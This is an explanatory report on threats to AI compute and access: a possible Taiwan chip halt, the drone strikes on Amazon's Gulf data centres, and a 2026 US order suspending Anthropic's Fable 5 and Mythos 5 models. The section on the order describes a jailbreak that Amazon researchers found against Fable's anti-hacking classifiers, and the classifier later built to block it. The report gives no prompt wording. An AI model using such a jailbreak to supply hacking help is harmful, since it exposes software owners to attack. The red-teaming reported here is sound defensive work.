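An earlier Bloomberg Economics study, *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, reached a similar figure. Its notes explain that the economists simulated sanctions and export controls by raising tariffs and other barriers in a model of world trade, which calculates how prices and quantities adjust. They used a separate statistical model to estimate the damage from financial panic, represented as a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. A key uncertainty, according to the notes, is how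 much of Taiwan's missing chip supply other producers could replace.

The $10.6 trillion therefore gives only a rough idea of the scale. Most of it has little to do with AI, because cars, phones and factory machinery need chips too, and a war would disrupt trade even in goods that contain no chips.

RAND, an American research institute, studied the politics of such a crisis with a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide how to respond. The participants included officials from the US executive and legislative branches. Such an exercise can expose decisions that nobody has prepared for, but it cannot measure how likely a war is or how much chip production it would stop.

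### What would happen to AI that is already running

Existing AI services could keep running if chip production stopped. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute installed, factories ship another 100 units a year, and owners retire 10 of the original units a year. After six months of normal production, the world would have 145 units (100 + 50 − 5). After six months without production, it would have 95. The last column of the table assumes that Taiwan's 90% of production stops and the other 10% continues.

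| Time since the interruption | Normal production | Complete halt | Only Taiwan stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 145 | 95 | 100 |
| One year | 190 | 90 | 100 |
| Two years | 280 | 80 | 100 |

If Taiwan alone stopped production, the remaining factories would make just enough chips to replace the retired ones. They might fall short, because some depend on Taiwan for advanced packaging. But owners could keep old chips longer than usual, since they often retire working chips to make room for more efficient ones.

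The example is fairly close to current growth. The Institute for Progress forecasts that American companies will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s in 2026, measured by total processing performance (TPP). Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so the industry would add about as much compute in one year as it had sold in all previous years.

A six-month halt would leave the world with about a third less compute than planned, though existing services would lose only a twentieth of theirs. Cloud companies would probably raise prices or limit new customers. A bank already using AI to check payments could carry on, but a hospital planning to start using it to watch for intruders might have to wait. Companies that own many chips would be in the best position, much as chipmakers were with helium, and users in countries with few data centres would have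 to bid against them.

A shortage of new chips would hurt attackers less than defenders, because attackers need so few. If defenders were counting on AI to check far more software or watch many more networks, the shortage would slow them down without doing much to stop attacks.

### Is China or the United States more exposed?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a shock in Taiwan and a break in trade ties.

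These tables can reveal indirect dependence that doesn't appear in a company's own purchases. Suppose a washing-machine maker spends 1% of its revenue on chips and 10% on electronic control units, and the maker of those units spends 30% of its revenue on chips. The washing-machine maker depends on chips worth 4% of its revenue, 1% directly and 3% through its supplier. To trace every stage of the supply chain, economists put each industry's purchases per dollar of output into a matrix, A. Total requirements are I + A + A² + A³ and so on, which equals (I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and each further term goes one step back in the chain.

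Standard input-output calculations measure inputs by their price, so Nexperia's low-priced chips would hardly count. They also usually assume that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, which leaves out the stocks and new suppliers that helped chipmakers through the helium shock. A ratio such as 2.7 is therefore better for comparing two economies than for predicting how much either would lose.

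China's greater exposure is plausible because it imports many components to build electronics for export. Technology goods made up 33% of its exports by August 2026, and technology-related products had risen to 37% of its imports, according to *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026). But the whole economy shares this exposure, including factories that make phones and washing machines.

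If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, the United States would lose more AI growth than China, because American chip designers rely on TSMC while Huawei uses a separate Chinese supply chain. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but if Nvidia could make almost no chips, Huawei might become the largest producer of new AI chips.

China would still need a long time to catch up. At the end of 2025 the United States had the equivalent of roughly 14 million H100s, and Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million. If the United States got no new chips, Huawei added the equivalent of 550,000 H100s a year (the top of the range expected for 2026), and both countries retired 10% of their chips annually, China would catch up after about 11 years. Faster growth at Huawei would shorten that, but Huawei depends on foreign memory, which a war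 would probably make harder to get. A Chinese leader who wanted to overtake the United States in AI would therefore gain little from a short interruption.

### Does dependence on Taiwan deter a war?

Taiwan's chip industry is often called its "silicon shield", on the theory that China would damage its own economy by attacking and that the United States would defend the island to protect its chip supply. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield by giving the United States a bigger interest in Taiwan's security. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that Washington use its dependence on Taiwan's chips to argue for stability, both at home and with Beijing.

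Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues instead that American export controls are making Taiwan's chip industry a target rather than a deterrent. If China cannot buy the best chips from Taiwan, it loses less when their production stops, while its American rivals lose a great deal. Lawfare also attributes much of the past peace to other causes, including the threat of American intervention and Beijing's hope that the Taiwanese might accept a political settlement. Both have weakened, and Xi Jinping has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027.

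The export controls cover advanced chips, but China's economy also needs huge numbers of ordinary ones. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that a general chip shortage would hurt China's economy more than America's. China therefore still has a reason not to disrupt the supply, though the controls weaken that reason for AI chips.

Even large economic losses may not deter a government that thinks its survival or territory is at stake. Iran, for example, closed the Strait of Hormuz to put pressure on its enemies, even though it exports oil from the Gulf itself. Iran was already under attack, however, so it is an imperfect comparison with China deciding whether to start a war.

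New factories in Arizona would reduce the damage to the United States from a war over Taiwan. They could also make the United States less willing to fight one, which is a good reason for Taiwan to keep its most advanced production at home. A country that only buys chips has an easier choice, because it has little influence over whether China attacks and would be better off with suppliers outside Taiwan if China did.

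## How vulnerable are data centres in wartime?

Installed chips keep working for years after factories stop making new ones, but only if the data centres that house them survive. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a near miss damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. In September, Amazon told customers that some of their data was permanently lost.

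### The strikes on Amazon

Amazon first reported that "objects" had struck a data centre in one of the three availability zones of its UAE region and started a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. Amazon expected to reconnect the zone within hours, but the next day it said that recovery would take at least a day, and it later confirmed that drones had caused the damage. By then a second UAE zone had also failed, and a zone in Bahrain had lost power.

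Water from firefighting added to the damage from drone strikes on AWS data centres. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* cites a Business Insider report that more than an inch of water flooded one data centre and that the strikes knocked out over a dozen racks of servers.

About 60 Amazon services went down, including rented servers, storage and databases. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a taxi and delivery app, reported problems. In the first days, Amazon's storage service got better at saving new files but still could not reliably retrieve old ones, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. Reporters described failures of ordinary cloud services rather than AI models, but AI models need the same power, cooling and storage.

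Iran has claimed a good deal more than Amazon has confirmed:

| 2026 | Amazon's statements | Iran's claims |
|---|---|---|
| March | Drones directly struck two sites in the UAE, and one landed near a site in Bahrain | It targeted the Bahrain site deliberately |
| April | A second Bahrain zone failed, which took the whole region offline | It "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's Bahrain data centre |
| July | No confirmation on its public status page | It destroyed an Amazon "intelligence data centre" in Bahrain |
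| September | It cannot recover data held only in Bahrain or only in mec1-az2 | None about the lost data |

Even if the July claim is true, that attack stopped no working service, because the Bahrain region had been offline since April.

Iran's stated reasons for the strikes also changed. In March, its Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. Amazon declined to comment. Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the Guards presented a later attack as retaliation for assassinations. The July attack was a response to American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that such strikes would make strategic sense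 whatever was on the servers, because they harm America's Gulf allies and use up their air-defence missiles.

Recovery has taken far longer than Amazon first expected. At the end of April, it predicted several more months of repairs in the UAE. In September, it was still working on two of the UAE zones and had given up on restoring the third. It promised customers in Bahrain only another update in early 2027.

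### Why three zones were not enough

According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon gives each cloud region at least three availability zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that a fire or a power cut does not stop the whole region. Light takes about a millisecond to travel that distance and back through a fibre cable, so a bank can save each payment in two zones before confirming it, and its customers will not notice a delay. A copy in Europe would be safer from a Gulf war but slower to update.

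This arrangement works very well if zones fail independently. Suppose each of three zones has a probability of 0.001 of being out of action at any given moment. Exactly two zones can be out in three ways, each with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.999, and all three are out with a probability of 0.001³. The probability that at least two are out is therefore about 0.000003, or 3 in a million.

Zone failures are not independent if a single attack can hit all three zones. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that such an attack has put the whole region out of action, the probability of losing two or more zones rises 34-fold, to about 103 in a million, and nearly all of that risk comes from the attack. Adding a fourth zone nearby would barely help, because the same drones could reach it.

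An attacker can disrupt a cloud region without hitting every zone. Suppose a region has three zones, each normally running at two-thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at full capacity. If two fail, the last one can do only half of the region's work.

One of Amazon's availability zones in Bahrain went down in March, and a second went down in April, before Amazon had repaired the first. A second zone is unlikely to fail during a repair that takes a day, but a repair that takes months gives an attacker time for another drone attack. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

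### Moving to another region

Amazon advised its customers to rebuild their systems in other regions, ideally in Europe. Most did, and in Bahrain most had left before the second zone failed. To move, a customer first needs a copy of its data outside the damaged region. Customers are responsible for their own remote backups, as Christian (2026) points out in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A customer also needs the software and settings to rebuild its systems, the keys to decrypt its files, available servers at the new site and a way to redirect its users there.

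Copying data can take a long time if nobody has done it in advance. A hospital with 500 terabytes of scans and records would need more than four and a half days to copy them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. DeepSeek R1's 670 gigabytes of weights would take about nine minutes over the same connection.

Finding chips is the harder part for AI. A company that runs its own copy of R1 may find that its cloud provider has already promised all the AI servers at the new site to other customers. Users of a closed model have an easier time if the developer already runs it in several regions, because the developer can send their requests to another region.

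American export controls also limit where replacement chips can go. Core42 and its parent G42, the UAE's main AI companies, can buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). After that, they must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence unless they have become American companies, a condition that the US rule does not define. If a drone destroyed one of their data centres after the deadline, they might have to wait for a licence before replacing the chips.

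Data-residency laws bar many banks, hospitals and government agencies from moving their data abroad. Christian argues that the strikes left such customers with no legal way to restore their services, though he names none of them, and Amazon has not disclosed how many customers did not move their data. A UAE bank could keep a second copy of its data with Oracle, which has cloud regions in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. That would satisfy the law and protect the bank from an Amazon failure, but both copies would still be within range of Iranian strikes.

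Oracle's customers have begun asking for a "digital embassy", a service that can move to another country but stay under the home country's control. An Oracle executive said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that this is possible now, although banks and some others would need approval from their regulators. They would be better off getting approval before a war, because a decision that takes a month would come too late for a bank whose payments have stopped.

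### When may an army attack a data centre?

The law of armed conflict treats data centres like any other object. Armies may attack one if it is a military objective, but not if it is a civilian object. Calling a data centre "critical" does not change this test, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains.

A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer the attacker a definite military advantage at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but the definition binds them as customary law.

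Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the test to the strikes. A data centre meets the first condition if it is processing an army's intelligence, but not if it trained a military model before the war and has done no military work since. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is not enough either, because the test depends on what the particular building does. When in doubt, the attacker must treat the building as civilian.

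No public evidence shows that armed forces were using the three sites. American rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases, so the most sensitive work was probably done elsewhere. Iranian media said one aim of the strikes was "to identify the role" of the data centres in supporting the enemy. Just Security objects that an attacker must establish that role before attacking. The Intercept (2026) instead describes the aim as highlighting the role, in which case Iran may have believed it already knew what the role was.

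Lawyers disagree about how much can be concluded from this. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) argues that the attacks were likely war crimes. The analysis in Just Security agrees that they were unlawful if the buildings had no current or planned military use, but finds too little public information for a definitive judgement. It is also unclear whether American and Israeli forces acted lawfully when they reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

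The deeper disagreement is about buildings with both military and civilian users. For example, a data centre might have five racks of servers used by an army and 95 used by hospitals and banks. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective, so the loss of the 95 civilian racks does not count against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must weigh that loss and call off the strike if it would be excessive compared with the military gain. Moffet and Travers argue that such a strike may be indiscriminate in any case, because a drone cannot pick out the army's servers.

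Even on the ICRC's view, it is unclear which civilian losses an attacker must consider. Foreseeable deaths count, for example if a hospital loses a service its patients need, but mere inconvenience, such as trouble with a banking app, does not. Lawyers have not settled whether a more serious loss of service counts if it causes no physical harm, or whether data is an "object". If it isn't, an attacker may not have to consider the permanent loss of customers' files, which was among the most lasting effects of the strikes on Amazon.

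*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), states that backups should not affect whether an attack on a data centre offers a military advantage. But Just Security notes that if an army has copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one data centre gains the attacker less, so the attack can justify less harm to civilians.

Moffet and Travers want governments to keep military and civilian work in separate buildings. That would be difficult in today's clouds. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider may separate the two only through software, while both rely on the same physical infrastructure. A hospital's systems may therefore run in the same building as an army's without the hospital knowing.

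### Building in the Gulf after the strikes

Construction has generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf despite the war, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The largest is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and its builders expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts before the end of 2026. Amazon also planned to open a Saudi cloud region in December, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reported. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the region is still attractive because its governments have money to invest for decades, its energy is cheap and it is close to users in South Asia and East Africa.

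Finishing a project already under way is weak evidence of confidence, though, because much of the money has been spent. New commitments are better evidence, and they are more modest. Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of Gulf investment in September, but only $2 billion of it was new. Oracle has added "a couple" of data centres in six months and plans more. But a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had still not signed a lease by September, more than a year after the announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

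The war is responsible for only some of the delays. Some projects are late because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, while others are waiting for equipment because companies are building data centres all over the world. EnterpriseAM reports that insurance costs have risen sharply but gives no figures. Contracts may also become harder to get out of, because a company that signs one now will struggle to argue later that an Iranian attack was unforeseeable. Hickey and colleagues therefore advise naming war explicitly among the events that excuse a failure to deliver.

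Sources told Reuters that the UAE's planned 26-square-kilometre campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some underground, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first phase will stay at its original site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops and which Iran threatened in a video in April. G42, which leads the project, said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Oracle has become reluctant to reveal where its new Gulf data centres are, but large buildings with their own power supply are hard to hide.

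Air defences can help protect data centres, but perhaps less than the average interception rate suggests. Soliman reports that by 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones and only 253, about one in 20, got through. He concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But if Iran sent 20 drones at one data centre and each had a one in 20 chance of getting through, there would be a 64% chance that at least one hit it. Two direct hits and a near miss were enough to cripple Amazon's UAE region and damage its Bahrain region. Thick concrete, spare parts and separate power supplies also matter because they limit the damage one drone can do.

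Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from a successful attack. If the UAE divided 5 gigawatts equally among five distant sites, destroying one would remove only a fifth of the capacity. But the UAE would have to defend five sites, each with its own interceptors and jamming equipment. Dispersal also suits inference better than training. Each site can answer its own users' requests, whereas the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and work best close together.

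## What happens when a government cuts off access to a model or cloud?

A government can cut off access to an AI model within hours, without touching the data centre that runs it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter containing an order about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Less than five hours later, both were unavailable to customers worldwide. The department lifted the order after 18 days, during which security teams were without one of their best tools. The order probably prevented few attacks, because the technique that had alarmed officials also worked on weaker models that remained available.

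### From release to recall

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that might help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to find and fix flaws in important software.

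Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's.

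Accounts of the next day conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

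Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos for its own foreign employees and for a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

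| 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Trusted Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved American organisations, with Anthropic seeking approval for more partners at home and abroad |

### What the government feared

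Officials have given several reasons for the order. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, emphasised the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes him as saying that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported.

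Sacks's worry was reasonable because Fable and Mythos are the same model, and only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. If someone had completely broken those safeguards, any criminal with a Claude account could have used a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

Amazon's report showed much less than that. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read it, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers got the models to repair faulty code and did several steps by hand to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report included code for attacking one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same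 code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The New York Times also reported that some of the officials involved came to see the Amazon document as misleading.

An earlier dispute might explain why the order also covered Mythos. The jailbreak does not, because Mythos had fewer safeguards to break and went only to trusted partners. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom,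 which some reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the US National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence seems to fit this dispute better than the jailbreak. Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor because it was fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models.

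### How one letter reached every user

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish a rule or ask for comments. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under this one, Anthropic had to get an "individually-validated license" before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Disobeying could have led to criminal penalties.

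Foreign users inside the United States counted because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt. On the government's reading, if an Indian engineer on a work visa used Fable at her desk in San Francisco, Anthropic would have exported it to India.

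Anthropic did not know which of its users were foreign, because neither the email address used to open an account nor the user's internet address reveals nationality. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a customer abroad can appear to be in Ohio by using a virtual private network, and that an American could forward Fable's answers to a foreigner. Anthropic had only hours to comply, so the only safe choice was to shut out everyone.

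R Street concludes that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, such as a chip with a serial number. The June order suggests that a complete ban can be easier to enforce when there isn't. Inspectors would need years to find every smuggled chip, but Anthropic could withdraw a model worldwide in an evening because it had never given anyone a copy. Banning only some users is harder, though it may become easier. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers begin checking users' citizenship, the government could cut off foreigners without interrupting Americans' access, and an order would face much less opposition at home.

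### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order's main legal weakness is that the model never left Anthropic's control. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that users across the border gain access to a capability without possessing the technology. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that authority.

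The government's November 2026 rule on rented chips largely avoids this problem because it puts conditions on selling chips abroad, which is plainly an export. Giving someone access to a hosted model involves no such sale, so the government can't attach conditions in the same way.

The deemed-export rule applies only if Anthropic "releases" technology to the foreign user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question is not a release, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release. Commerce could reply that access allows distillation, which gradually transfers the technology. The essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. The rule exempts object code even though an engineer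 can laboriously do this. This is a good argument, though distillation is more than a theoretical risk if Chinese developers have copied Claude on the scale that Anthropic alleges.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, including some hacking tools. If Fable gave someone in Poland working code for such a tool, that would then be an export.

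But that theory would not cover a Polish student's history essay, and Lutnick banned every foreign use of both models. To justify a total ban, the government would have to show that Fable's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones, so the legal argument depends on the same disputed facts as the security argument.

Lutnick's order is also broader than the two grounds he cited for it. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia but not Canada or France. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement based on the second ground unprecedented.

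Four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters did not need one.

No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The uncertainty favours the government, because a developer that gets the next letter can either comply at once and negotiate, or risk prosecution to test a legal theory in a case that may take years to decide.

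### Did the order prevent attacks?

How many attacks a recall prevents depends on what the withdrawn model adds to the tools attackers already have. If criminals can get the same help from GPT-5.5 or a downloaded copy of Kimi, withdrawing Fable prevents no attacks. This was true of the technique in Amazon's report, if Anthropic's tests were sound.

The order may still have protected against other jailbreaks that nobody had found. Anthropic expects researchers to eventually discover a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June, even after thousands of hours of testing before its release. Nobody knows how to build perfect safeguards, so withdrawing a model until it has them would mean withdrawing it permanently.

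The shutdown led to one improvement, a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic might have trained the same classifier even if Fable had stayed online. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, as Moussouris had predicted. Defenders need a model that can repair a flaw, explain it and test the repair, and she argued that removing that ability would make the model worse at defence.

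If Fable's safeguards had really collapsed, a recall would have kept criminals from abilities that they could not yet get from an open-weight model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released five weeks after Fable, still could not complete a browser attack in government tests. Moussouris's claim that restricting these models does "nothing to impede attackers" therefore goes too far. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, expects many Chinese systems to match Fable within months, but even a few months' delay would have been useful. The government's mistake was to treat a minor finding as if the safeguards had collapsed.

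A shared way of rating jailbreaks would help with that. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. But the companies have a commercial interest in keeping their models on sale, so officials would want to check the scores themselves.

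### What defenders lost

Anthropic's other models kept running, which limited the losses of Fable's customers. A company that used Fable to write software could switch to Opus 4.8 and accept slower or poorer work. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that some customers had built Fable into automated systems, which stopped in the middle of a task. Their contracts were little help because, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, an 18-day suspension fell between the short outages for which suppliers usually give credits and the long ones that let a customer cancel.

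The Mythos partners lost more, because they were using the model to find flaws before attackers did, and by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at it. The government also had the least reason to fear these organisations, since it had approved most of them itself. None of them had access to the model for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer.

Christakis points out in *The Anthropic episode* that nationality is a poor security filter. The order covered a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American cybercriminal. The worldwide shutdown hid this flaw by cutting off both. The flaw would matter more if developers could enforce a ban on foreigners alone.

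### Was it a "kill switch"?

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disputes the claim by many European politicians that the order was a "kill switch" Washington had used against Europe. US officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, and seem to have been content when it did. They had no quick legal way to order that directly. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to stopping them, emergency sanctions powers require a threat from abroad, and no agency can recall AI software as regulators recall medicines. Export control was the strongest tool available, and it applies only to foreigners.

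This is a convincing account of the motive for the order of 12 June, but when the government partially restored access to Mythos two weeks later, it did treat Americans differently from their allies. American organisations got the model back and foreign ones did not. The government may have started with the companies it knew best, but a bank in Lyon with unpatched software would have been just as exposed whatever the reason.

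Other critics worry more about precedent than motive. Rostoum argues that the United States has shown that it can cut off AI on its own authority, with immediate effect worldwide and no meaningful recourse. R Street thinks that any future administration could use the same tool against a company it dislikes, and notes that the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, which was vulnerable to the same technique. An administration official told Axios that other models had not reached the level of Mythos. That would explain a restriction on all models above a certain level of ability, but not one that officials justified by citing a technique that also works on weaker models.

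The American government does not accept this kind of dependence for itself. On 5 June, a week before the letter, it issued a security memorandum requiring that no commercial supplier be able to disable an AI system that American forces rely on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the government then compelled Anthropic to do to American allies what the memorandum forbids.

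The Peterson Institute for International Economics, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, warned that ad hoc American controls could help China by driving customers to its models. Those customers would still be dependent, because Beijing could restrict future Chinese models too. However, they could keep any weights they had already downloaded, an option Fable's users did not have.

Rozenshtein and R Street disagree about the remedy. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if Washington is going to switch models on and off. R Street sees mandatory approval as the red tape that the administration had promised to avoid. Only days before he received the letter, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, but he wanted it to be based on outside assessments and protected against political favouritism. A standing law would at least let a hospital or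 bank know in advance what could make it lose access to a model, which the June order did not.

### The prosecutor's email

A cut-off can also affect a single person. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Such sanctions generally bar American companies from providing services to the person named. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing staff at the court, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

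Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected. Both versions are consistent with Khan losing his account while the court kept its service. Who disconnected him remains disputed, since Microsoft's statement leaves open whether it closed the account or the court did so after talking to the company.

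The sanctions named one man, so it was possible to disconnect him without cutting off his colleagues. Anthropic could not limit the disruption in this way under an order that covered most of the world's population. An email address is also much easier to replace than a whole court's servers and records. The case therefore shows that American sanctions can cut off an individual inside a foreign institution, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft would shut down an entire institution.

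### Review before release

Once a government has used its power to cut off access, developers may follow its voluntary requests without another order. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier plan set the period at 90 days, but he dropped it after the industry objected. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path, and a person familiar with the June events described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

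Cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic. The company had told the government several times about Fable's planned release, and a source close to the company said that officials did not object. American and British government testers had also helped to probe Fable's safeguards. A review can find some problems early, but passing it does not guarantee that the government won't intervene later.

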